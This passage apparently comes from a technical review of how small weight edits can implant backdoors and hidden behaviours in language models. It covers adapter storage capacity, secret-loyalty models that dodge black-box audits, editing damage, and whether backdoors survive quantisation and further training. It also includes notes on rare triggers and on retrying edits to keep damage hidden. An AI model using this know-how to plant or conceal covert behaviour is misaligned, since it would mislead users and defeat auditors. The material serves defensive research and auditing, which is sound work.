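More than one small edit can fix the same fault. Syed's edit adds nearly the same vector everywhere, while Astra's adds an amount that depends on the text. The two edits point in almost unrelated directions. In Syed's tests, Astra's edit scored 52.1% with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Adding Syed's largest edit at half strength raised the score to 62.2%, although he chose that strength from three options using the same test problems.

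A constant needs few weights partly because it applies to every input, so the model needs no extra weights to detect when to apply it. This also means it cannot serve as a backdoor, which has to respond to some inputs and not to others.

### What random positions add

Syed tested whether the choice of weights matters by comparing trained weights at random positions with those that had the largest gradients. The choice clearly mattered when he trained 1,398 weights. When he trained 139,750, random positions worked almost as well, so finding that many suitable weights took no special knowledge of the model. He tested no sizes in between, so the size at which random positions begin to work is unknown. Astra changed 131,072 weights in the same model, and Syed concludes that an edit of this size is not small for this behaviour.

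In this control, Syed chose at random which weights to change but trained their values, whereas Altaf added random values to the weights and damaged the model. Together, these results suggest that many different sets of weights can easily be trained to produce a behaviour, even though random changes to those weights would almost never produce it.

The same control would help in studies of backdoors. Without it, a report that an edit changed 0.02% of a model's weights doesn't show whether those weights were special.

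### How much new content an adapter can hold

To measure storage, an experimenter needs content that a model cannot already know or guess. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. A token then carries 11 bits and a sequence 704. A model that gives a sequence x the probability p(x) could compress it to −log₂ p(x) bits, so an adapter has stored

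704 + log₂ p(x)

bits of it, or none if the result is negative. Tan and colleagues increased the number of sequences until the total stopped rising.

LoRA adapters on a model with 2.2 million weights stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 when all the weights were trained. Rank-one adapters on two Qwen2.5 models reached 2.0 to 2.5 bits, and the figures were still rising when training stopped. Feed-forward adapters stored about 1.5 times as much as attention adapters of nearly equal size, and more than four times as much in Qwen2.5-0.5B. This fits the finding that trained backdoors tend to be in the feed-forward layers.

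Pretraining did not increase the amount of arbitrary content an adapter could store. On a base model with random weights, an adapter at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's token scores were too small to make any token likely. After Tan and colleagues added one trainable number to scale the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on the pretrained model with the same addition. This supports the explanation well, because a random network has no refusal behaviour to switch off and no mathematical ability to bring out, yet an adapter on it can store at least as much arbitrary content.

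The training method also affects how much an adapter stores. Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct three-digit addition by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, using the same kind of adapter. Both reached about 94% accuracy or slightly more. The supervised adapters stored about 193 bits specific to their 2,000 training examples, and the reinforcement-learning adapters stored about 57. Both amounts are a tiny fraction of the adapter's capacity of several million bits.

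In a second task, the training data contained secret codes. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of the information in eight-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, because it can only reward answers that the model produces, and the model rarely or never produced the codes by chance.

This difference helps explain a result from TinyLoRA. On GSM8K, a model with 13 trained parameters reached 91% accuracy with reinforcement learning but only 83% with supervised training, which uses some of the parameters' capacity to fit details of the examples. The difference also suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour a model already shows occasionally, but is poorly suited to installing an arbitrary payload. The evidence comes from one small model and two artificial tasks, so it is only suggestive for larger models.

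### One token and one neuron

The capacity figures can be used to estimate roughly how many parameters a payload needs, though this calculation is the report's own and not taken from the studies. A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries log₂ 150,000, or about 17 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, storing it would take roughly nine parameters. One rewritten neuron in a model of width 4,096 has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 parameters, about 1,400 times as many.

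The gap shows that a neuron can store far more information than one token contains. Lazarus needs a neuron per token because it edits the last layer, so its neuron count is weak evidence that payloads with more information need more room in the weights. The measurements on random sequences are much better evidence.

The gap does not show that nine weights could hold a working backdoor. The smallest LoRA adapter in the capacity experiments had 12,288 parameters, coincidentally the same number as this neuron, and stored many sequences at once. Storage per parameter also fell as adapters shrank, from 3.40 bits at rank 16 to 2.39 at rank one, so the measured rates cannot be assumed to hold for nine parameters.

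The estimate also covers only the payload, but a backdoor must recognise its trigger too. Specifying one of the 6 × 10¹⁸ possible triggers in Khilar's experiment takes about 62 bits, or another 31 parameters at the same rate. The edit must also leave the model's response to every other input unchanged, so each text that resembles the trigger adds a condition that the neuron's reading weights must satisfy. The extra change this requires depends on the inputs. It was unusually small for Astra's six-weight backdoor in the digit classifier, because ordinary images rarely resemble the trigger.

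Seventeen bits is also too high an estimate for a token that the original model already makes fairly likely. If the model gives the token probability p, the information needed is −log₂ p bits, which is only 3 bits when p is one in eight. This fits the bit-flip experiment on set questions, in which plausible wrong answers took far fewer flips than unrelated ones. Existing behaviour and new content therefore differ in degree, and the less likely a payload is under the original model, the more information is needed to implant it.

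### A loyalty instead of a phrase

Unlike backdoors with fixed payloads, some hidden behaviours require judgement, such as advancing somebody's interests in whatever way suits the situation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with a limited version of this. The models had a secret loyalty, meaning that they covertly favoured a particular person or group, called the principal, which in this case was a politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise, they were meant to behave as ordinary assistants.

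Lamerton and Roger trained rank-16 adapters for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights on 60,237 artificial conversations. Some of the conversations showed the loyal behaviour. The others showed the model refusing in near misses, where either the user's views did not meet the condition or the politician was somebody else. A KL penalty kept each model close to its original behaviour on everyday conversations.

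The loyalty appeared in about 70% of suitable test conversations at all three sizes, but in at most 2.5% of conversations that did not meet the condition and at most 1% of those about other politicians. When Lamerton and Roger trained a 7-billion-weight model without the near misses, the last two rates rose to 22% and 19%. The KL divergence on everyday conversations hardly differed between the versions and stayed below 0.006, so measuring it would not have revealed the loss of precision.

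For comparison, a backdoor with one fixed phrase as trigger and another as payload was trained using the same adapter settings. It worked on every triggered input after 896 training samples. The model took much longer to learn to withhold the payload when the trigger was absent. At around 1,000 samples, the payload appeared on 21% of inputs without the trigger, and this fell to 1% only by 16,000 samples.

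The loyalty took the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the complexity of the payload. But the activation condition was also more complex, since the model had to judge a user's views over several turns, so either or both could explain the difference. The comparison also measures the amount of training data needed, not the size of the weight change. The adapter's rank was 16 throughout, so it is unknown whether a smaller one would have been enough.

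Auditors who could only question the models found the loyalty hard to detect. Using five standard techniques, they found nothing unless they knew which politician it favoured, and even then the best technique exposed it in only 17% of attempts. But the behaviour was also unreliable. An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the condition elicited it in 40% to 50% of conversations, and the unmodified 1.5-billion-weight model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations. The models' selective tendency to encourage certain users does not show that a model can pursue someone's interests over a long task or adapt when a first attempt fails.

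None of the closed-form edits, rewritten neurons, AI-written edits or bit flips described so far has produced even this limited loyalty. Most produce a fixed label, a set phrase or a general failure. *Concept-ROT* comes closer, because its trigger is a topic rather than a specific string and the model's answers vary with the question, but the implanted behaviour is only a failure to refuse. The rank-one adapters that cause emergent misalignment have no trigger.

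A small edit might still be enough if the model already represents the principal, the user's extreme views and a disposition to encourage them, because the edit would only have to connect these representations. If the model has to learn new distinctions to tell suitable situations from similar but unsuitable ones, the edit would have to be large enough to encode those too. Nobody has measured how much of the loyalty models' judgement came from the original model and how much from the adapter.

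## Damage to other abilities

A larger edit can hold a more complex behaviour, but it can also disturb more of what the model already does. Most of the evidence about this damage comes from research on correcting facts. Researchers often use sequential editing, inserting hundreds or thousands of facts one after another, and then test the model's other abilities.

### How an edit reaches other inputs

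A rank-one edit adds r · k′ times its shift to the output for any other key k′, so it affects every input whose key overlaps with r. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) analyses how these effects add up. Keys in real models overlap, so each new edit disturbs both the original knowledge and the facts inserted earlier. An edit would change only its own fact if every fact's key were at right angles to all the others.

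Suppose each edit also shifts the output for the same unrelated key, by 1% as much as it shifts the output for its target. One such edit is probably harmless. After 1,000 edits of equal size, the output for the unrelated key has moved by ten full shifts if the small shifts all point the same way. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the total is about a third of a full shift.

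*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured this build-up in GPT-2 XL. After 15 ROME edits, the total absolute change in the edited matrix was about seven times as large as after one. Equal-sized changes in random directions would have made it only about four times as large, so either the edits partly reinforced one another or the later ones were bigger. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that a long run of ROME edits raised the sum of the absolute weights in the edited GPT-2 XL matrix by 317%. MEMIT raised it by 61%, and ordinary fine-tuning by at most 0.27%.

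How fast the norm can grow depends on whether the editor accounts for earlier edits. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive upper limits for several kinds of editor. When MEMIT inserts facts one at a time, the row vector of each rank-one update is at most 1/(2√λ) long, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the old keys' matrix K₀K₀ᵀ. Each edit therefore adds at most a fixed amount, so the limit for t edits is proportional to t.

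Other editors, including the usual form of AlphaEdit, also add the keys of all earlier edits to the matrix they invert. That matrix grows with the number of edits, so the t-th edit can change the weights only about 1/t as much as the first, and the limit on the total change grows like log t. Liu and colleagues propose a third kind of editor, which after every edit gives the same weight matrix as if MEMIT had received all the facts at once. Its limit does not grow with t. All three limits assume that the keys and the required shifts stay bounded, which stops being true once a model starts to collapse.

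Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, explain the damage through the condition number of the edited matrix:

κ = σ_max / σ_min

Here σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Ma and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far an old key would have to move for the edited matrix to return its old value, and this limit rises with κ. In Llama-2 7B, σ_min barely changed during editing but σ_max rose. The largest singular value of the accumulated MEMIT edits was 7.46 after 10 edits, 23.39 after 100 and 935 after 200.

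A rising upper limit does not prove that the actual damage rises. The condition number also leaves out which directions the edits changed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that direction matters. They added random changes of equal norm to feed-forward matrices in Llama 3 8B. Changes along the strongest singular directions sharply reduced the model's scores, while changes along the weakest had almost no effect. In a separate run of 2,000 MEMIT edits, the scores held up for about 1,000 edits and then collapsed. By the end, the strongest directions were almost at right angles to the original ones.

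### Abilities after many edits

Gu and colleagues tested four editing methods on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B, using eight tasks that included mathematics, summarising and answering questions. Scores fluctuated but generally fell as edits accumulated. They also report that a single edit with one of the methods, KN, reduced LLaMA-1's scores on every task to nearly zero. KN adds scaled word vectors to selected neurons, so this result does not apply to calculated edits such as ROME.

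The number of edits a model can take before it loses other abilities varies widely with the editing method and the model. Ma and colleagues found that Llama-2 7B kept its abilities through about 50 ROME or MEMIT edits and declined noticeably after 100. MEND, which trains a second network to predict weight changes, caused serious damage after 20 edits. After 300 MEMIT edits, GPT-2 XL's task scores had changed little, while those of Llama-2 7B and Llama 3 8B were close to zero.

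Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used a different set of facts and saw much less damage from ROME. They inserted 107 ordinary facts into Llama-2 7B:

| Test | Original | After 107 ROME edits | After 107 MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 78.5% | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 57.1% | 56.6% | 47.5% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a last word) | 68.1% | 67.3% | 49.2% |
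| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 18.6% | 17.3% | 1.2% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 37.3 | 37.5 | 99.8 |

ROME lowered each of these four scores by at most 1.3 percentage points.

### Single edits that break a model

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Yang and colleagues applied single ROME edits from the CounterFact set, each to a fresh copy of the model, and counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000. The model collapsed after 77 of the edits to GPT-2 XL, 85 to GPT-J and 21 to Llama-2 7B, or between 0.1% and 0.4% of the set for each model. In the worst GPT-J case, perplexity rose from 50 to 184,391 and the LAMBADA score fell from 61.4% to zero.

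*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had called such cases "disabling edits" and described them as a fundamental limitation of ROME. These edits moved the weights about a thousand times as far as other edits did, even when they were the first made to the model.

The cause was an error in ROME's published code, found independently by Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) in *Rebuilding ROME* and by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. ROME divides its update by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, where k is the average key over several random openings. The code used that average for one k and the key from the bare prompt for the other. When both keys are the same, the divisor is always positive and is small only if the key is small, but two different keys can bring it close to zero, which makes the update extremely large.

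In GPT-2 XL, the divisor averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for the edits that caused collapse. In nearly all the edits that caused collapse in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single word at the very start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier text to attend to, so its key differs greatly from the average key over prompts that have text before the subject.

Using the average key throughout removed the collapse. The highest perplexity among the GPT-2 XL cases fell from 26,085 to 70.7, compared with 68.8 for the unedited model. However, only 5% of the corrected edits worked on the original prompts, whose keys still differed from the average. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the prompts, all of the edits worked.

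Gupta and colleagues then made 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J with corrected code and saw no sudden collapse, but gradual damage remained. For subjects similar to the edited ones, the true answer stayed more probable than the false one in 80.6% of cases when each edit was made to a separate copy of the model, but in only 59.5% when all the edits were made to the same copy.

### Repairs and newer editors

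Several repairs try to restrain the weight change. Ma and colleagues' method, PRUNE, takes the sum of all the edits and finds its singular values. It leaves a value σ alone unless it exceeds the original matrix's largest singular value, σ_max, in which case it replaces σ with

σ_max + log_α(σ) − log_α(σ_max)

where α controls how strongly the method compresses the excess. With PRUNE, Llama-2 7B stayed close to its original scores after 100 MEMIT edits, which otherwise reduced them to nearly zero.

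A model can keep its other abilities even when most of the edits fail. In a harder test, Ma and colleagues used ROME to change the definitions of 200 concepts. With PRUNE, the model's reasoning score was 72.9 instead of zero, but only 36% of the edits still worked.

Xu and colleagues' editing anchor compression modifies each edit before it is applied to the weight matrix. It scores each entry of ROME's value vector by multiplying the entry by its gradient, which estimates how much the entry matters for the new fact. It then sets the low-scoring entries to zero and retrains the others with a penalty on their size. This preserved more than 70% of the general abilities of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B and took about as long as ordinary editing, but the abilities still declined after many edits. Gu and colleagues' repair, RECT, keeps only the 40% of weight changes that are largest relative to the original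 weights.

These repairs delay the damage but do not remove its cause. Liu and colleagues applied PRUNE, RECT and two similar methods to a version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits, and found that the methods helped for only a few hundred edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports a score of zero for both PRUNE and RECT after 8,000 edits.

Editors that account for earlier edits can make many more edits before the model degrades. With Liu and colleagues' method, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91.3% of its edited facts after 10,000 edits. Its score on the general knowledge test MMLU was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. The old finding that a few hundred edits ruin a model therefore still holds for editors that ignore earlier edits, but not for sequential editing in general.

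Newer methods can still badly damage some models. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with each of five model-editor combinations. Three fell to about the level of guessing on MMLU, including AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even though the edits themselves scored 100%. Anand estimated the covariance of ordinary keys from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened AlphaEdit's null-space constraint.

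### One edit compared with hundreds

Results from hundreds of edits are weak evidence of the damage from one, because overlap, norm and condition number all get worse as edits accumulate. KL divergence grows with the square of a small weight change, so one edit causes roughly a thousandth of the divergence of 1,000 equal edits in unrelated directions, or about a millionth if those edits all point in the same direction. This approximation breaks down in a collapsed model, so nobody can work backwards from a collapse to the damage from the first edit.

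Researchers studying sequential editing insert facts automatically and continue even when an edit does harm. Someone installing a single backdoor can inspect the result, discard it and try again. They can also choose a trigger that rarely occurs in ordinary text, whereas the keys for facts come from names that are common there.

Even a careful single edit can damage a model's other abilities. A backdoor that must work in many contexts needs a broader change than a single fact does. The first closed-form version of Lazarus used only a few neurons but badly disturbed an 8-billion-weight model. The damage from one edit has to be measured directly, and it may be too small for common tests to detect.

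### How many problems a test needs

If a model solves a share p of n independent problems, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For a model that solves 60%, this gives 8.9 percentage points with 30 problems and 0.63 points with 6,000. To compare an edited model with the original, an experimenter needs the error of the difference, which is √2 times as large if the two models face separate sets of problems:

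| Problems per model | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference | Loss detected in four out of five experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.9 points | 12.6 points | About 35 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 4.9 points | About 14 points |
| 6,000 | 0.63 points | 0.89 points | About 2.5 points |

The last column uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Detecting a one-point loss at that threshold would take about 38,000 problems per model.

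Liu and colleagues' benchmark scores are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that each test had 200 questions. The fall in Qwen3-8B's MMLU score from 72.5% to 70.5% would then mean four fewer correct answers, too few to distinguish a small loss from chance.

Giving both models the same problems and comparing their answers one by one is far more efficient. Let b be the share of problems that only the original model solves and c the share that only the edited model solves. The loss is b − c, with a standard error of

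√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

If b is 1.5% and c is 0.5%, the loss is one point. With 6,000 problems, the standard error is 0.18 points, so the loss is clear. With 30 problems, the standard error is 2.6 points, and there is a 55% chance that no result changes. These figures assume that each model always gives the same answer to the same problem. Random sampling adds noise, which repeated attempts can reduce.

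### Success scores that help the model

Measurement can also exaggerate how well an edit works. Many studies of factual editing use teacher forcing, in which the experimenter feeds the model the correct answer up to each token and checks whether it predicts the next one. If an answer has three tokens and the edited model gets the first one wrong, it may still predict the other two after being given the correct first token. It would then score two out of three, even though its own answer would have been wrong.

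Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this kind of scoring with a more realistic test, in which the model received an instruction, wrote its own answer and stopped where it normally would, and another language model judged the result. Editing studies typically report success rates of about 96%. In the realistic test, six editors averaged 38.5% on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had previously answered wrongly. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, while GRACE, which stores corrections outside the original weights, lowered the average with 1.2%.

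Separate tests on Llama 3 8B show how much each part of the scoring contributes:

| Change in scoring | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes its own tokens instead of receiving the correct ones | From 93.0% to 85.1% | From 90.7% to 78.6% |
| Model stops by itself instead of at the correct answer's length | From 78.3% to 55.6% | From 70.4% to 52.9% |

Cutting off the answer therefore inflated the scores more than teacher forcing did. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics and then kept repeating his name.

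Teacher forcing inflates measured success mainly because partly correct answers earn credit. Lazarus's tests on recorded contexts avoided this by requiring every payload token to rank first, but they still could not show what the model would write afterwards.

### What KL divergence adds

Accuracy changes only when an edit turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.8, accuracy can stay the same, but the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions will be above zero. KL divergence can be measured at every token, so a text of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 measurements. Because it is never negative, changes in opposite directions cannot cancel as they can in an accuracy score.

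In Anand's experiments, editing damaged a model without changing its accuracy on MMLU. After 1,000 edits through a cautiously tuned LoRA adapter, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.75% on MMLU, the same as before, but its perplexity rose from 9.8 to 29.0. Its accuracy when given retrieved documents that contradicted one another fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. Random changes of matching size left both MMLU accuracy and perplexity almost unchanged.

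Editing research usually measures side effects by locality, which checks whether answers to a few unrelated questions stay the same. *The Butterfly Effect* describes a collapsed GPT-2 XL that had a perfect locality score and a healthy one that scored zero. The paper recommends perplexity as a quick check for collapse and mentions an earlier proposal to measure KL divergence instead. For small changes, KL is the better choice because perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that comes next, and gains on some tokens can offset losses on others.

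KL measured on ordinary text still misses leakage on inputs that resemble the trigger, and damage on kinds of text missing from the sample, such as the contradictory documents Anand used. The average can also hide large changes at a few positions, so the highest values need checking too. KL also doesn't show whether a change is harmful, since a new choice of wording can raise it as much as a new mistake can.

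Small divergences also add up over long answers. If the KL divergence averages 0.002 per token on text that the original model writes, it totals 10 over an answer of 5,000 tokens. The edited model will then often write a different answer, which may be just as good. Measuring KL divergence on a fixed text cannot show whether it is, because every preceding token comes from that text rather than from the edited model. The experimenter also has to let both models write freely and judge the results.

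### Comparing methods at equal success

A fair comparison of two editing methods would use the same model, behaviour and success rate, because a method can look harmless just by doing very little. When Yang and colleagues tried MEMIT on the 107 facts that had caused collapse, GPT-2 XL's perplexity stayed low, but only 23 of the edits worked. In their later study, GRACE left every unrelated answer unchanged after 1,000 edits, but it succeeded on only about 2% of the facts in the realistic test.

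Most methods have a setting that controls the trade-off between success and damage, such as the scale of a neuron's output or the weight that MEMIT gives to old memories. An experimenter could adjust each method until its backdoor works on a fixed share, such as 99%, of the same unseen triggered inputs. Any remaining differences in KL, leakage and changed answers would then reflect the methods themselves. Each method should also get the same number of attempts, because extra tuning alone can reduce side effects.

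BadEdit's comparison with fine-tuning on the full training data comes close to this standard, because both methods installed the same backdoor in GPT-2 XL with nearly equal success. But the fine-tuning changed every weight, so the result doesn't show how BadEdit compares with a small adapter. None of the experiments described so far compares a rank-one edit, a rewritten neuron and a merged adapter in the same model at equal success.

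## Whether an edit survives rounding and further training

People often change a released checkpoint before using it. They may quantise it, storing each weight in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. They may prune it by setting some weights to zero, average it with another model, or fine-tune it for their own task. Any of these steps can weaken or remove an implanted behaviour, though quantisation sometimes strengthens it.

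### What rounding does to a small change

Quantisation moves each weight to the nearest point on a grid. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give a common rule:

Q(w) = s × round(w / s), with s = max |w| / 2^(N − 1)

Here N is the number of bits and s is the step between grid points. The maximum runs over a group of weights, often 64, that share one step.

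Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.08, so that the step is 0.01 at 4 bits. Here is what happens to three possible changes:

| Original weight | Edited weight | Original at 4 bits | Edited at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Rounding erases the first change. The second is equally small but crosses a rounding boundary, so rounding makes it five times as large. The third spans several rounding steps and survives almost unchanged, as most of a rewritten neuron's weights would.

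If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere within a rounding step of size s, a change of size δ moves it across a boundary with probability δ/s. Rounding therefore erases a change smaller than half a step more often than not, and *QUAIL* (2026) makes a similar point. A weight that crosses a boundary moves by a whole step, so the average movement is (δ/s) × s = δ. On average, rounding thus preserves a change spread over many weights, but concentrates it in a few large jumps.

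The dense edit to SmolLM3-3B in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* had a relative norm of only 0.54%. If typical weights were 0.03 and the rounding step 0.01, each weight would change by about 0.00016, and roughly 1.6% of the weights, or about 180 of the 11,000 or so in each row, would round to a different value. If all of them contributed equally and in the same direction, a row's total shift would typically be within about 7% of the intended one. Real activations are uneven, so the error would be larger. The backdoor might still work but become less precise, because the editor had tuned the row vector so that its responses to near-triggers cancelled out, and random rounding errors would disturb that balance.

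A very large weight makes rounding coarser for the rest of its group. If an edit raises one weight to 0.8, the step grows to 0.1, and every other weight in the group smaller than 0.05 becomes zero. When groups run along the rows of a matrix, a neuron's input weights fill their own groups, but its output weights each share a group with 63 weights from other neurons. In a model of width 2,048, one output vector with very large weights would therefore coarsen the rounding of 2,048 × 63 = 129,024 weights that the edit didn't change. Lazarus uses long output vectors, so quantisation could add to its side effects.

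The averaging argument fails if the original weights already lie on the grid, as they do when a developer releases a model in quantised form. Rounding then undoes any change smaller than half a step, provided the grid stays the same.

### Edits after quantisation

This may explain a result from Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DAQ*. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 to converse in a particular style, scored from 0 to 2. The base model scored 0.215 and the tuned model 1.709. Converting the tuned model to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, lowered the score to 1.081. Choosing step sizes to minimise the rounding error gave scores as low as 0.260, while choosing them to preserve the sign of each weight change gave scores as high as 1.761. DeepSeek had released the base model in FP8, so minimising the error probably brought back something close to that release's rounding grid. Yu and colleagues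 instead attribute the loss of style to the small size of the changes.

Unlearning, which trains a model to forget chosen material, also tends to make small changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the material they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Eight-bit quantisation made little difference.

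Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, measured factual edits directly. They made 50 edits at a time to Llama 3 8B, either before or after quantising it to 4 bits with one of two methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Their error figures imply these success scores:

| Editing method | AWQ, better order | AWQ, worse order | GPTQ, better order | GPTQ, worse order |
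|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 93% | 92% | 84% | 81% |
| Fine-tuning | 99% | 95% | 79% | 43% |
| LoRA | 100% | 92% | 58% | 21% |

Editing first generally worked better with GPTQ, and quantising first worked better with AWQ. The order changed the MMLU score by at most about 2 points, so a general benchmark would not have revealed the lost edits. The steepest losses came between 4 and 2 bits.

In *CACHE-UK*, Lakra and Feng (2026) edited a 4-bit model with about 3 billion weights. Their versions of ROME and MEMIT succeeded on nearly every original prompt but on only 15% and 12% of paraphrases, respectively. They don't report the same test at 16 bits, so quantisation may not have caused the low success on paraphrases.

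A hidden behaviour may change even when the weight change that produces it survives rounding. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a hidden preference for pandas. They trained adapters on number sequences written by a copy of the model told to love pandas, then merged the adapters into the weights. When asked for a favourite animal, the merged models gave "panda" a probability of 53% to 56%, compared with 17% for control models.

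Eight-bit quantisation hardly changed this preference. At 4 bits, the HQQ method raised the probability to 61–67%, while NF4 lowered it to 28–30%. Both methods preserved more than 99% of the weight change along its original direction, and their rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within each group of 64 weights, the probability ranged from 25% to 77%, so the arrangement of the errors mattered more than their size.

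Models trained openly on text about loving pandas were much more stable, staying between 50% and 53% with the same two 4-bit methods. But they had trained for far fewer steps, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The study covers one harmless preference in one model and did not test a backdoor with a trigger.

Egashira and colleagues have also shown that someone can deliberately build a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after quantisation. Anyone deploying a quantised model therefore has to test the quantised weights, because the 16-bit checkpoint may show more or less harmful behaviour than the quantised model does.

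### BadEdit after further training

When Li and colleagues trained their BadEdit models further on clean data, most of the backdoors continued to work:

| Backdoored task | Further training | Success in GPT-2 XL, before and after | Success in GPT-J, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Film reviews | 100% / 100% | 100% / 89.3% |
| News topics | News articles | 99.95% / 99.9% | 100% / 85.1% |
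| Factual statements | General instructions | 99.8% / 99.9% | 99.97% / 99.85% |
| Negative opinions | General instructions | 96.4% / 82.5% | 96.9% / 84.4% |

For comparison, the backdoor they had installed in GPT-2 XL by fine-tuning on 15 film reviews fell from 73.65% to 22.17%.

A rare trigger helps a backdoor survive because clean data gives training little reason to correct it. Suppose one training step uses a position with activations a, and the loss has gradient e at the layer's output. With learning rate η, plain gradient descent changes the down projection by −η e aᵀ. The output for the trigger's key k then changes by

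−η (a · k) e

This is close to zero if ordinary activations are nearly at right angles to k. No clean example contains the trigger, so the payload never produces an error for training to correct.

Other small edits have similar protection. If a token is absent from the training data, its row in the embedding table receives no gradient, unless the model also uses the table to score its output. The gradient for a neuron's output vector is proportional to the neuron's activation. In the earlier example, the activation was 24.8 when the gate was open and 0.17 when it was closed, so the output vector would receive less than 1% as much gradient with the gate closed.

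This protection is incomplete. Common optimisers such as Adam divide each gradient by its recent typical size, so weights with tiny gradients can still move noticeably. Training also changes earlier layers, so the trigger may produce a key that no longer matches the edit.

### How factual edits decay

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and later training. This table shows the success rate of 1,000 facts from zsRE before and after training on commonsense questions:

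| Model | Editor | Before | After LoRA training | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

MEND's edits also decayed. Across four models, a variant of LoRA lowered their success rate by 18 or 19 points.

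These results give an attacker less reason to expect BadEdit's backdoors to persist. BadEdit uses the MEMIT formula, and its success rates after further training come from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Facts inserted with MEMIT survived full training in those two models, but most did not in Llama 2.

AlphaEdit's edits often decayed more than MEMIT's, although the two hardly differed in GPT-J. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite directions that ordinary text does not use, because doing so does not increase the training loss. But changing those directions does not reduce the loss either, so it is unclear why fine-tuning would change them. Another possible explanation is that the keys shift. AlphaEdit relies entirely on the part of a key that lies in those directions, so a small shift there could remove much of the edit's effect.

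A model that loses an edit does not always return to its original answer. In one case, an edit had replaced "Paris" with "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Among the examples Cheng and colleagues examined by hand, edits with rare words as answers tended to disappear more often than edits with common ones.

In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) compared edited facts with facts a model had learned in pretraining. Models knew about 80% of the pretrained facts both before and after fine-tuning, but generally forgot more of the edited ones. ROME's edits were among the least durable after training on web text, sentiment classification or general instructions. They lasted best when the new training data was factual statements in the same format as the edits.

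### Which layers training changes

Wen and Zhang also edited layer 10 of GPT-2 XL and then trained only five consecutive layers at a time. The loss of edited facts was greatest when those five layers were centred on layer 10. When they instead edited layer 1 and trained only the layers after layer 40, the edited facts lasted as well as the pretrained ones.

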